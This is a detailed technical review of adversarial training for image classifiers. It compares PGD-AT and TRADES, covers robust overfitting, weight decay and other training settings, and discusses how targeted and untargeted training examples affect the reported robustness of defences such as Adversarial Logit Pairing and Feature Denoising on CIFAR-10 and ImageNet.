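In TRADES, β sets the balance between clean and robust accuracy. A small β gives results close to ordinary training, while a large β favours a model whose output changes very little anywhere within the perturbation budget. PGD-AT and TRADES differ most on images that the model misclassifies without any attack. PGD-AT always pushes the model's output on the perturbed image towards the true label. The TRADES penalty pushes it towards the model's prediction on the clean image, even when that prediction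 is wrong, so only the first term of the loss corrects the error.

For a time, TRADES seemed clearly better than PGD-AT. In Croce and Hein's evaluation, the released TRADES model had 53.08% accuracy under AutoAttack, nine points more than the PGD-AT model from Mądry's group.

### Robust overfitting

Much of that lead came from when training stopped. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry's group and measured accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack throughout training. They trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training set) and reduced the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) after epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first reduction, robust accuracy on the test images jumped to 56.8%. It then declined to 48.6% by the end of the run, while the loss on the perturbed training images kept falling.

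Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting. In ordinary training, longer runs seldom hurt test accuracy, so researchers had little reason to look for it. They found the same decline on four datasets:

| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
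| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

The decline was smaller with ℓ2 budgets than with ℓ∞ budgets on SVHN (1.2 points), CIFAR-10 (2.7) and CIFAR-100 (5.7), but larger on ImageNet (31.8). The ImageNet figures are the least certain because Rice and colleagues obtained them by continuing to train models that another group had released, and the error rate under the ℓ∞ budget still varied by about nine points over the last five epochs.

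TRADES overfits too. Its published code reduces the learning rate at epoch 75 and stops training one epoch later, close to peak robust accuracy. When Rice and colleagues trained it to the end of the longer schedule, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. The model from Mądry's group was trained without early stopping, so the published comparison was between TRADES near its peak and a model that had already overfit.

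Rice and colleagues then gave PGD-AT the same advantage by keeping the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) with the best robust accuracy. Under the 20-step PGD attack that the TRADES paper had used, PGD-AT reached 57.7%, compared with 56.6% reported for TRADES. Under their own, slightly stronger version of PGD, PGD-AT reached 56.8% and TRADES 55.0%. They concluded that early stopping alone could match the gains of almost all recent improvements to adversarial training.

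Choosing the checkpoint by its accuracy on the test set can unfairly inflate the reported accuracy, because the same images are used to select the model and to evaluate it. The effect seems small here. Rice and colleagues repeated the experiment on a smaller network, setting aside 1,000 training images to choose the checkpoint. The chosen checkpoint had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on that set.

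Other remedies worked less well than early stopping. Smoother learning-rate schedules still led to overfitting and peaked lower. Wider networks were more robust, but their robustness declined just as clearly. On the smaller network, cutout, which blanks out a patch of each training image, ended at 51.2%, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, ended at 50.9%, compared with 53.1% for early stopping.

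All of these figures come from PGD attacks, so in principle the decline could be specific to PGD. Liu (2023), in *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline*, found it under AutoAttack as well. Liu trained ResNet-18, a much smaller network, with the usual PGD-AT recipe on CIFAR-10, and then changed one or two components:

| Change to PGD-AT | AutoAttack accuracy, best checkpoint | AutoAttack accuracy, last checkpoint |
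|---|---|---|
| None | 47.88% | 41.07% |
| Random erasing | 47.55% | 45.52% |
| Square loss | 48.43% | 44.73% |
| Both | 49.75% | 47.39% |

Random erasing, which is nearly the same as cutout, improves PGD-AT by 4.5 points at the last checkpoint but makes it slightly worse at the best checkpoint. Replacing the cross-entropy with the squared error gains 3.7 points at the last checkpoint and 0.6 at the best. Both changes mostly slow overfitting, which is useful, but a baseline with early stopping already avoids most of the damage from overfitting.

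### Weight decay and other settings

Early stopping doesn't fully explain why the PGD-AT models that Rice and colleagues trained were more robust than the one from Mądry's group, because they were more robust even at the end of training. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) looked for the cause in settings that papers rarely discuss. They listed the CIFAR-10 training settings of 21 adversarial training papers and found training lengths from 30 to 300 epochs and batch sizes from 32 to 256. Weight decay was 0.0002 in nine of the papers, 0.0005 in eight and 0.0001 in four.

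Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update, which discourages the network from relying on large weights. To measure its effect, Pang and colleagues trained the same network with PGD-AT three times, changing only the weight decay. They used WRN-34-10, a wide ResNet with 34 layers and ten times the standard width. They trained for 110 epochs and kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy under ten-step PGD.

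| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

With a weight decay of 0.0005, AutoAttack accuracy rises by almost six points while clean accuracy barely changes, so a developer who tuned weight decay on clean images would have no reason to prefer that value. Pang and colleagues observed that models with less weight decay learn faster at first but begin to overfit earlier. Overfitting doesn't fully explain the difference, because 0.0005 still did better when they reduced the learning rate before overfitting could begin.

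This finding is compatible with that of Rice and colleagues, who found weight decay less effective than early stopping against overfitting. They tried only widely spaced values, starting at 0.0005, and tested whether weight decay could replace early stopping, whereas Pang and colleagues used early stopping throughout and tested what weight decay added to it.

Several other settings also made a difference:

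- **Batch size.** With the learning rate fixed at 0.1, WRN-34-10 had 56.60% accuracy under ten-step PGD with batches of 128 images, but 50.17% with batches of 512. Raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size brought the second figure back to 55.49%.
- **Optimiser.** On ResNet-18, stochastic gradient descent with momentum gave 48.51% under AutoAttack. Adam, a popular alternative, gave 44.04%.
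- **Weaker training attacks.** Some methods stop the PGD search early on each training image. One version raised the clean accuracy of ResNet-18 from 82.52% to 86.52% and lowered its accuracy under ten-step PGD by only 0.9 points. Under AutoAttack, however, it lost 1.9 points.
- **Batch normalisation.** This component rescales a network's internal values, using averages taken either from the current batch or from a running record. Using the running record while generating the training attacks raised clean accuracy by about one to two points and changed AutoAttack accuracy by less than 0.4.

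Gradually increasing the learning rate or the budget at the start of training had almost no effect. Pang and colleagues ran these experiments only on CIFAR-10 and warn that the best values may differ elsewhere. The effect of a setting also varies with the training method. Raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 improved PGD-AT by 3.5 points, but improved two faster forms of adversarial training by only 1.1 and 1.4 points.

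### Where the spread comes from

The published models combine several of these differences. Croce and Hein give their architectures and scores:

| Model | Architecture | Budget | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, Mądry's group | WRN-34-10 | 8/255 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| PGD-AT, Engstrom's group | ResNet-50 | 8/255 | 87.03% | 49.25% |
| PGD-AT, Rice and colleagues | WRN-34-20 | 8/255 | 85.34% | 53.42% |
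| TRADES | WRN-34-10 | 0.031 | 84.92% | 53.08% |

Engstrom, Ilyas, Santurkar and Tsipras released the second model, a ResNet-50, in 2019 with a software library called *robustness*. The model is five points more robust than the first, a WRN-34-10, although the first is a larger network, so network size can't explain the difference.

The controlled runs by Pang and colleagues allow a rough breakdown of the 9.4-point gap between the first and third models. Their PGD-AT run with the same architecture and weight decay as the released model from Mądry's group reached 48.72%, 4.7 points higher than that model. The two runs differ in checkpoint choice, training length and learning-rate schedule. Raising weight decay to 0.0005, the value that Rice and colleagues used, adds another 3.5 points. Doubling the width to WRN-34-20 adds 1.1 more, giving 53.26%, almost exactly the score of the model from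 Rice and colleagues.

How much each change contributes depends on which is made first. At a weight decay of 0.0002, doubling the width adds 0.3 points, and then raising the weight decay adds 4.2. In either order, architecture accounts for a small part of the difference, and the whole difference occurs within a single method.

The table also seems to show that PGD-AT and TRADES are equally good, but the PGD-AT model is twice as wide. It also faces a slightly larger budget, since 8/255 is about 0.0314. Rice and colleagues describe their own comparison as using one architecture, WRN-28-10, for both methods, whereas Croce and Hein list the released TRADES model as a WRN-34-10. The runs by Pang and colleagues offer a cleaner test, because they trained both methods on WRN-34-10 at ε = 8/255 with the same batch-normalisation setting:

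| Weight decay | PGD-AT: clean | PGD-AT: AutoAttack | TRADES: clean | TRADES: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 48.72% | 84.50% | 50.94% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 52.19% | 84.04% | 53.83% |

When both methods use the same weight decay, TRADES leads PGD-AT by 2.2 or 1.6 points under AutoAttack, depending on the value used, and trails by about two points on clean images. Under AutoAttack, TRADES leads by 5.1 points if only it uses the better weight decay, and PGD-AT leads by 1.3 points if only PGD-AT does. The choice of weight decay alone can therefore make TRADES look much better than PGD-AT, slightly better or worse.

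These runs also qualify the claim that early stopping accounts for nearly all the progress since PGD-AT. Early stopping accounts for most of the lead that TRADES appeared to have, but TRADES seems to keep a small advantage in robust accuracy, with a similar loss in clean accuracy. Ten-step PGD understates this advantage. At a weight decay of 0.0005, TRADES leads by only 0.8 points under ten-step PGD, half its lead under AutoAttack.

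### What a fair baseline run has to match

Researchers who propose a new defence need to train PGD-AT themselves on the same architecture, because a score copied from an earlier paper is rarely good enough. In experiments by Pang and colleagues, switching from ResNet-18 to WRN-34-10 with the same recipe raised AutoAttack accuracy from 48.51% to 52.19%, a larger gain than many new methods achieve.

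*Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) compares two defences that try to increase the distance between each image and the nearest point at which the model's label changes: a simple loss function by Elsayed and colleagues, and a more elaborate method called DyART. Brooks and colleagues added parts of DyART to the simple loss one at a time, using CIFAR-10 and a network called VGG-16. Their best DyART model had 33.24% accuracy under AutoAttack, while every version of the simple loss had close to zero. They did not train a PGD-AT model on VGG-16, so the results don't show how either defence compares with that baseline. The 48.51% that PGD-AT reaches on ResNet-18 can't be compared directly with these results, because the architecture and the training recipe both differ.

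The methods being compared must also use the same training data. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images with machine-generated labels to PGD-AT, its best robust accuracy on the smaller network rose from 53.3% to 59.8%. The original DyART results relied on ten million synthetic images, which Brooks and colleagues left out to isolate the effect of the loss function. Comparing a method trained on extra images with PGD-AT trained on the standard 50,000 mostly measures the effect of the extra images.

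Training length is harder to match because methods learn at different speeds. After the same number of epochs, one method can be at its peak and the other past it. It is better to give both the same maximum length and choose each checkpoint by its robust accuracy on held-out training images. The attack used for this choice has to work on both models, because selecting with a weak attack can favour models on which it fails. Brooks and colleagues selected some of their models by accuracy under APGD with the cross-entropy loss. One version of the simple loss had 49.26% accuracy under that attack, almost 16 points more than DyART, but only 0.13% under AutoAttack.

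Identical settings are not always fair, either. Liu also tried a rescaled form of the square loss, which could not be trained at the usual learning rate of 0.1 and needed a starting value of 0.001. Using the baseline's learning rate would have made it look useless. The tuning effort should be equal instead. If authors try 20 combinations of learning rate and weight decay for their own method, they should try about 20 for PGD-AT. Authors have an incentive to tune their own method more, and few report how many settings they tried for each.

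Finally, both methods need several runs with different random seeds. The results quoted here from Pang and colleagues and from Liu give one figure per setting, and the ranges that Rice and colleagues report are for variation over the last five epochs, so we can't tell from any of them how much a second run would differ. If robust accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the difference between single runs of the two methods has a standard error of about 0.57 points, and a one-point lead could easily be luck. With five runs of each, the standard error falls to 0.25 points and the same lead becomes convincing. But five PGD-AT runs with ten attack steps take as much compute as 55 ordinary training runs, which is probably the main reason so few papers include them.

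## Training experiments: targeted or untargeted examples

PGD-AT normally trains on untargeted examples, for which each PGD step raises the loss on the true label y. A developer can instead push each training image towards a chosen wrong class t, in which case each step lowers the loss on t.

Training on targeted instead of untargeted examples changes only the attack. The weight update still uses the true label, so an image of a panda that the attack has pushed towards "lemur" is labelled "panda" in the training batch.

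In the min-max objective, the attacker raises the same loss that the trainer lowers. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead lowers the loss on the target label t, while the trainer still lowers the loss on the true label y. The perturbation stays within the budget, so its loss on y can't exceed the worst case, but it can be much lower. The size of this gap depends mostly on the target.

### Choosing the target

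Developers have chosen the target class at random from the wrong classes, or used the wrong class with the lowest probability (the least likely class) or the highest (the most confusing class). For the panda image, lemur is the least likely class and gibbon is the most confusing.

In *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, Wang and Zhang (2019) tested one-step attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. Its accuracy was 55.8% under the untargeted attack, 55.4% when the attack targeted the most confusing class, and 75.5% when it targeted the least likely class. They suggest that targeting the least likely class is less effective because a small change can rarely turn an image into a class that looks very different. It makes sense that the first two accuracies are close, because an untargeted attack already favours raising the logit of the most confusing class. Random targets also make weak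 examples on average, as Lindqvist found on undefended models.

Untargeted examples are not spread evenly over the wrong classes. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that the examples PGD-AT generates on CIFAR-10 tend towards certain classes. The formula for the usual inner step does not itself prioritise any particular wrong class, and *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the step that way.

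### Label leaking

The original reason for using targets was to avoid label leaking, a failure of one-step training that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio described and named in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). Models they trained on FGSM images were much more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones. FGSM uses the true label to compute a single, very predictable change, so the change carries information about the label, and a network can learn to use that information.

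An attack that uses the true label can leak it to the model through the perturbation. For example, if FGSM always brightened one corner pixel in pandas and darkened it in gibbons, a model could classify every attacked image from that pixel without learning anything about the animals. It would look extremely robust to FGSM but have no protection against an attacker who left the pixel alone. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio count a label as leaked when the model correctly classifies an image attacked using the true label but misclassifies the same image attacked without using it. They recommended one-step methods that do not use the true label directly, such as one that replaces it with the model's top prediction. Targeting the least likely class also avoids using the true label.

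Wang and Zhang tested this remedy on CIFAR-10 by training six models with one-step attacks, varying only the target and whether the attack began from a random perturbation:

| Training examples | Random start | Clean accuracy | FGSM | 7-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | no | 55.2% | 99.1% | 0.0% |
| Least likely class | no | 92.6% | 97.9% | 0.0% |
| Most confusing class | no | 86.4% | 70.7% | 40.3% |
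| Untargeted | yes | 89.8% | 55.8% | 48.0% |
| Least likely class | yes | 91.4% | 46.6% | 36.0% |
| Most confusing class | yes | 89.9% | 62.6% | 48.4% |

Targeting the least likely class did not prevent the failure. Without a random start, that model was more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones and had no robustness to PGD. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) also reports label leaking in models whose training attacks never used the true label. It suggests another explanation, that one-step training curves the loss around each image so that a step along the gradient lowers the loss instead of raising it. The two explanations are hard to separate, because the least likely class can itself reveal the label. If the least likely class for cat images is nearly always "truck", a perturbation towards "truck" suggests that the image shows a cat.

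The random start helped more than any choice of target. With it, untargeted training and training towards the most confusing class came within 0.4 points of each other under PGD, which is less than the sampling error, while training towards the least likely class lowered accuracy by 12 points. *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) had already compared untargeted, least-likely and random-target FGSM, and found that the untargeted attack was the most effective whichever of the three a model was trained on. It therefore used untargeted examples, on the grounds that training needs strong attacks.

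That argument has limits, because a somewhat weaker training attack seems to reduce robust accuracy only slightly. Wang and Zhang also trained a model with two large PGD steps instead of the usual seven small ones, and it had 46.2% accuracy under 100-step PGD, compared with 47.2% for the usual recipe. Training with an attack that aims at the least likely class reduces robust accuracy much more.

The original motive for training on targeted examples, avoiding label leaking, no longer applies to PGD-AT. According to the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), label leaking does not occur in PGD-based training. One-step training is still used as an alternative that needs less compute, called fast adversarial training, but the resulting models can still lose their robustness to multi-step attacks. Researchers now call this failure catastrophic overfitting.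 *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) traces it mainly to images that the model misclassifies or classifies with low confidence.

### Random targets in PGD-AT and TRADES

Targets might still be worth using if they improved clean accuracy. Levi and Kontorovich (2023), in *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training*, tested this on CIFAR-10 by replacing the untargeted attack in PGD-AT and TRADES with PGD towards a random class:

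| Method | Training examples | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | untargeted | 85.10% | 51.52% |
| PGD-AT | random target | almost 88% | 45.94% |
| TRADES | untargeted | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| TRADES | random target | 85.99% | 52.32% |

With random targets, PGD-AT gained almost three points of clean accuracy but lost 5.58 points of robust accuracy. Pang and colleagues got a better trade by stopping the training attack early on each image. Their ResNet-18 gained four points of clean accuracy and lost only 1.9 points under AutoAttack. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but PGD-AT with random targets lost about four times as much robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy it gained.

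The loss is unsurprising because a random target is rarely the class that matters. If an attacker can change the model's prediction for a particular cat image only to "dog", random targeting produces that example in one epoch out of nine, or about 22 times in 200 epochs. With 100 classes, it would do so about twice. The loss from random targets may therefore be larger on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, although an attack that misses its target can still produce a useful example.

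The TRADES result is much weaker evidence. Its drop of 0.76 points is barely larger than the standard error for two separate test sets of 10,000 images. The untargeted row also matches, to the second decimal, the scores that Croce and Hein give for the publicly released TRADES model. Levi and Kontorovich may therefore have compared their own random-target run with a model someone else trained with different settings. In the runs by Pang and colleagues, changing only the weight decay changed the TRADES score by almost three points, so a difference of 0.76 points could easily come from the settings. TRADES may be less sensitive to targets because it also trains on the clean image, but this experiment isn't enough to establish that.

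The large drop makes the PGD-AT result more convincing, but the result comes from a short appendix and covers only one dataset and one kind of target. Levi and Kontorovich say their results are averages of five runs, but they don't report the spread for this comparison. There seems to be no published replication on another dataset, even in work from 2025 and 2026, though one would be easy to miss in a literature this large.

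### Giving attacked images their own classes

Levi and Kontorovich ran that comparison to check whether random targets would help other methods as much as they had helped their own method, Double Boundary Adversarial Training. This method adds an adversarial class for each original class, so a CIFAR-10 model has 20 outputs. For example, a clean panda image keeps the label "panda", and its perturbed copy gets the label "attacked panda". At test time, the model takes the higher probability from each pair and predicts the class whose pair scores highest, so either label counts as correct for a panda image.

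An untargeted attack can fail here because it pushes the image away from "panda", and the nearest alternative may be "attacked panda", which does no harm. Levi and Kontorovich avoid this by drawing a random target from the other 18 outputs. They also expected varied targets to make the adversarial classes more general.

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Random target | 95.01% | 40.08% |
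| Least likely class | 95.67% | 34.42% |
| Untargeted | 92.18% | 44.13% |

As with PGD-AT, random targets raise clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy. But the table's results for this method all use a weight of 1 for the adversarial classes in the loss. When Levi and Kontorovich raised the weight to 4 with random targets, the model reached 93.24% on clean images and 44.47% under AutoAttack, slightly better than the untargeted version on both. They don't report tuning the weight for the untargeted version, which might have improved too. Still, random targets look like a reasonable choice for this method, though not for PGD-AT.

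The method as a whole is much less robust than PGD-AT. Its accuracy falls from 54.61% under PGD to 40.08% under AutoAttack, while PGD-AT's falls only from 54.46% to 51.52%. Levi and Kontorovich attribute the difference to adversarial classes that are oriented towards PGD, the attack that produced them. As in label leaking, the model may partly be recognising the attack. The method's accuracy under AutoAttack rises from 40.08% to 50.31% if the attacker ignores how the model merges each pair of outputs.

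The problem was more extreme in a later experiment by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), reported in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*. They also gave clean and perturbed CIFAR-10 images entirely separate labels, and their model did very well against ten-step PGD but collapsed under AutoAttack. Their final method instead splits each label between the two classes. They tested it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet with three runs each, but generated the training examples with an untargeted attack, so the results don't extend the comparison of targets to those datasets.

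### Bilateral Adversarial Training

The best-known method that trains on targeted examples is the one Wang and Zhang based on their six-model experiment. It is "bilateral" because it perturbs both the image and the label. It shifts the image to a random starting point, then takes one step towards the most confusing class. It also moves some of the label's weight from the true class to the wrong classes, leaving the true class with between 50% and 90% on CIFAR-10. If the wrong classes share the moved weight equally, this is label smoothing, a common technique in ordinary training.

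In their experiments, targeting contributed little to accuracy. Under 20-step PGD, one-step training with a random start gave 42.9% accuracy. Targeting the most confusing class raised this to 43.4%, and then perturbing the labels as well raised it to 55.3%, so the label change accounts for 11.9 of the 12.4 points gained. Perturbing the labels also improved their multi-step PGD-AT model, from 47.6% to 53.2%.

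Croce and Hein later tested two bilateral models, for which they list reported accuracies of 58.6% and 66.9%. Under AutoAttack the models had 29.35% and 26.93%, far below the 44.04% of the PGD-AT model from Mądry's group. Wang and Zhang had checked for gradient masking by transferring attacks from other models, and took it as a good sign that these did less damage than white-box attacks. Separate results for each attack show where the robustness disappeared:

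| Attack | Model reported at 58.6% | Model reported at 66.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted APGD, cross-entropy | 59.09% | 69.62% |
| Untargeted APGD, logit-ratio loss | 40.33% | 36.58% |
| Targeted APGD, logit-ratio loss | 33.61% | 29.73% |
| AutoAttack | 29.35% | 26.93% |

The logit-ratio loss divides the gap between the correct logit and the largest incorrect one by another gap between logits, so rescaling the logits doesn't affect it. Switching from cross-entropy to this loss lowered the two models' accuracy by 19 and 33 points, although part of the drop may come from restarts, which the cross-entropy attack didn't use. Targeting specific classes lowered each model's accuracy by about seven more points.

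The perturbed labels are a plausible cause. They train the model to spread probability over the wrong classes, and an untargeted cross-entropy attack weights each wrong class by its probability. If nine classes have similar probabilities, the attack follows an average of nine directions that may partly cancel.

The collapse is therefore poor evidence against targeted training. The bilateral models differ from PGD-AT in the target, the labels and the number of attack steps, and the labels had by far the largest effect on the original scores. A fairer test would be to run AutoAttack on the two models that Wang and Zhang trained with a random start and ordinary labels, one on untargeted examples and the other on examples targeted at the most confusing class. They report only FGSM and PGD results for those two on CIFAR-10.

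### When a target could help

The main argument for choosing targets, besides clean accuracy, concerns classes that look alike. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) reports that PGD-AT and TRADES reduce robust errors less for cats and dogs than for other CIFAR-10 classes. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* conjectures that such gaps arise partly because training examples drift towards some classes more than others, and proposes balancing this drift.

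Random targets would balance the examples, but they would also train the model less on the pairs of classes it confuses most. The model might then confuse clean images of cats and dogs less often, because it would no longer have to keep such a wide margin between the two classes, but attacks on those images might succeed more easily. This would fit the overall result for PGD-AT, but Levi and Kontorovich don't report that experiment's results by class.

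The min-max objective calls for training examples as close to the worst case as possible, and these can be targeted. Attacking towards every wrong class and training on the most harmful result would fit the objective well, but with ten classes and ten steps per attack, it takes 90 attack steps per weight update instead of ten, or roughly eight times the total computation. Targeting only the most confusing class approximates this with less computation, and it matched untargeted training in Wang and Zhang's one-step experiment. If the developer also reselects that class at every step and maximises its logit minus the correct class's logit, the attack becomes an untargeted attack on the margin loss.

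## Case studies: random-target evaluation on ImageNet

In 2018, researchers who built robust ImageNet classifiers usually chose target classes at random for both training and testing. Other groups later attacked two well-known defences from that year, Adversarial Logit Pairing and Feature Denoising, without fixed targets, and the results show how much random targets had inflated the reported scores.

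### Why testers drew targets at random

Nearly 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds. An untargeted attack on a photograph of a German shepherd succeeds if the model classifies it as a Doberman, a mistake some people would make without any attack. A high success rate might therefore consist largely of confusions between similar classes. If the tester draws the target at random from the other 999 classes, it is another dog breed only about 12% of the time. In the remaining cases, the attack has to make the model classify the dog as something other than a dog, such as a teapot.

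Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) gave random-target evaluation its best-known endorsement in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, where they attacked other people's defences. They ran untargeted attacks on the whole test set for MNIST and CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet they used 1,000 images with random targets. In an early version of the paper, they called this "a more meaningful metric, especially for this dataset".

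Two of the attacked defences were for ImageNet, and the accuracy of both fell to 0%. Using random target classes made these results harder to dismiss, because an untargeted attack can succeed just by causing confusion between similar classes, such as two dog breeds.

A defence can pass a random-target test more easily than an untargeted one. In the latest version of their paper, Athalye and colleagues recommend random targets for evaluating attacks, and add that defenders have the harder task of arguing robustness to untargeted attacks. Engstrom and colleagues likewise wrote that the advice does not extend to adversarial training or to showing that a defence is secure.

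A tester can also ignore dog-breed swaps in an untargeted evaluation by merging related classes and counting only errors that leave the group. The attacker can still look for the easiest class to reach outside the group. However, confusing similar classes can be harmful. For example, ImageNet includes both king snakes, which are not dangerous to people, and diamondback rattlesnakes, which are venomous.

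### Adversarial Logit Pairing

In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, which proposes a defence, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) cited the advice as their reason for reporting only targeted attacks on ImageNet. They also used targeted examples in training.

Their method, usually shortened to ALP, adds a penalty to adversarial training:

loss = J + λ · average over images of D( z(x), z(x + δ) )

Here J is the cross-entropy on a mixture of clean and perturbed images, z(x) is the list of logits for image x, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. D measures the distance between the logits for the clean image and those for its perturbed version with an ℓ2 loss. If an attack changes the logits for panda, gibbon and lemur from 4, 2 and 1 to 2, 3 and 1, the squared differences are 4, 1 and 0, and D is their sum, 5.

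Ordinary adversarial training teaches the model that a perturbed panda is still a panda, but not that the image resembles the particular photograph it was made from. Kannan and colleagues hoped that the adversarial logit pairing (ALP) penalty would teach this. The penalty resembles the one in TRADES, except that it compares logits instead of probabilities. Adding 3 to every logit of the perturbed image, for example, leaves its probabilities unchanged but can increase the ALP penalty.

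They evaluated an InceptionV3 network (a standard ImageNet architecture) at ε = 16/255, using one-step and multi-step attacks aimed at a random class or the least likely class. They reported the lowest accuracy that any of these attacks produced:

| Training method | Accuracy under the strongest attack tried |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.7% |
| PGD adversarial training on mixed batches | 3.9% |
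| ALP | 27.9% |

A ResNet-101 trained with ALP reached 30.2%. ALP added 24 points on InceptionV3, compared with 3.2 points on MNIST and 2.5 on SVHN, which are smaller datasets.

The multi-step attacks used at most ten steps of at most 2/255. Ten such steps can move a pixel by at most 20 brightness levels, but the budget runs from 16 levels below the original value to 16 above it, a range of 32. A pixel that starts near one end of that range cannot reach the other end before the attack stops.

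Engstrom and colleagues re-tested ALP on a residual network that Kannan's group had released with its code. They found that raising the number of PGD steps from the code's default of 20 to 100 significantly reduced accuracy. They then wrote their own version of PGD and ran it for up to 1,000 steps, or until it converged.

At ε = 16/255, this attack reduced accuracy to 0.6% with random targets and 0.1% without a target. With random targets, the model predicted the target class on 98.6% of images. An undefended network also had roughly 0% accuracy at this ε.

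Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss around individual test images. Compared with the ordinary network, the ALP model sometimes had a lower loss close to the image and a bumpier loss surface around it. PGD needed more steps on this surface but still succeeded.

One possible cause is that the penalty applies only to perturbations the training attack finds, so a model can reduce it either by keeping its logits stable across the whole perturbation budget or by making the attack fail. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, saw the attack fail on CIFAR-10 when they ran adversarial training with only one or two PGD steps. The loss surface became jagged, and accuracy under a multi-targeted attack was 0.0%, compared with 45.9% for a model trained with four steps. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) gives a similar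 diagnosis of ALP and related methods.

Kannan's group acknowledged the result in private correspondence, but said that the published figures came from different, unreleased models, which they were investigating. This objection is reasonable because the 27.9% figure came from an InceptionV3 network and the re-test used a residual network, so the re-test does not directly disprove the original measurement. It would be surprising if a defence that failed completely on one network gave real protection on another, but only testing the original models could show whether it did.

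### Too few steps or too weak a goal

The original evaluation of ALP had two faults. The attacks ran for too few steps, and they aimed at a class that was rarely the easiest to reach. The published results fill three of the four cells needed to separate these faults:

| Attack | Random target | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10 steps | 27.9% (unreleased model) | not reported |
| Up to 1,000 steps | 0.6% (released model) | 0.1% (released model) |

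Most of the drop in accuracy appears to come from the extra attack steps. With random targets in both cases, accuracy is 27.3 points lower under the longer attack. Switching that attack to an untargeted goal lowers accuracy by only another half a point. The first comparison is between two different models, but Engstrom and colleagues also saw accuracy drop on a single model when they increased the number of steps from 20 to 100.

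However, this does not show that the random-target goal was harmless, because after 1,000 steps towards a random class, almost no correctly classified images were left for an untargeted attack to break. An untargeted attack with ten steps might also have exposed the problem if it could reach similar classes quickly, but neither group reports one.

Engstrom and colleagues also criticised the use of targets in training, but they did not retrain the model with untargeted examples, so the size of this effect is unknown. Targeted training probably doesn't explain the collapse by itself. In Levi and Kontorovich's CIFAR-10 experiment, random targets lowered PGD-AT's robustness by 5.6 points but left most of it intact.

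### Feature Denoising

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, used far more attack steps but kept the random targets. They had noticed that small changes to an image grow as they pass through a network, until the internal feature maps show strong activity in parts of the picture that contain nothing relevant. Their remedy was to add blocks that smooth these maps:

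1. The block replaces the features at each location with a weighted average over all locations. In the best version, a learned measure of similarity sets the weights.
2. A small learned layer, called a 1×1 convolution, processes the averaged features.
3. The block adds the result to the original features, so that smoothing doesn't erase useful detail.

Xie and colleagues put four of these blocks into a ResNet-152 and trained it only on perturbed images, each made with 30 PGD steps towards a random class at ε = 16/255. Training even the plain ResNet-152 took 52 hours on 128 GPUs. In testing, they attacked each of the 50,000 validation images towards one random class and counted any wrong label as an error.

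| Model | Clean accuracy | 10 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | not reported | 49.7% | not reported |
| ResNet-152 | 62.32% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| ResNet-152 with denoising | 65.30% | 55.7% | 42.6% |

The most surprising result is the plain ResNet-101, which uses neither denoising nor logit pairing. Its accuracy is almost 22 points above the 27.9% claimed for ALP under a ten-step attack. Xie and colleagues caution that the networks and implementations differ. Even so, adversarial training evidently works much better on ImageNet than the 3.9% baseline that Kannan and colleagues reported, and a gain over such a weak baseline is little evidence of what logit pairing contributes.

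The longer attacks lowered accuracy by about 13 points for both versions of ResNet-152, but increasing the number of steps from 1,000 to 2,000 barely lowered it further. Unlike the released ALP model, these models resisted attacks towards random classes. The number of steps still affected comparisons between designs. Removing the 1×1 convolution from the denoising blocks lowered accuracy by 3.6 points under a 10-step attack and 8.7 points under a 100-step attack.

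Denoising improved accuracy by 3.2 points under 10-step attacks and 3.4 points under 2,000-step attacks. Sampling error cannot explain differences this large on 50,000 test images, though variation between training runs might explain part of them. The denoising model was also 3.0 points more accurate on clean images. After 2,000 steps it kept 65% of its clean accuracy, compared with 63% for the plain model, so most of its lead under attack may come from being a better classifier in general.

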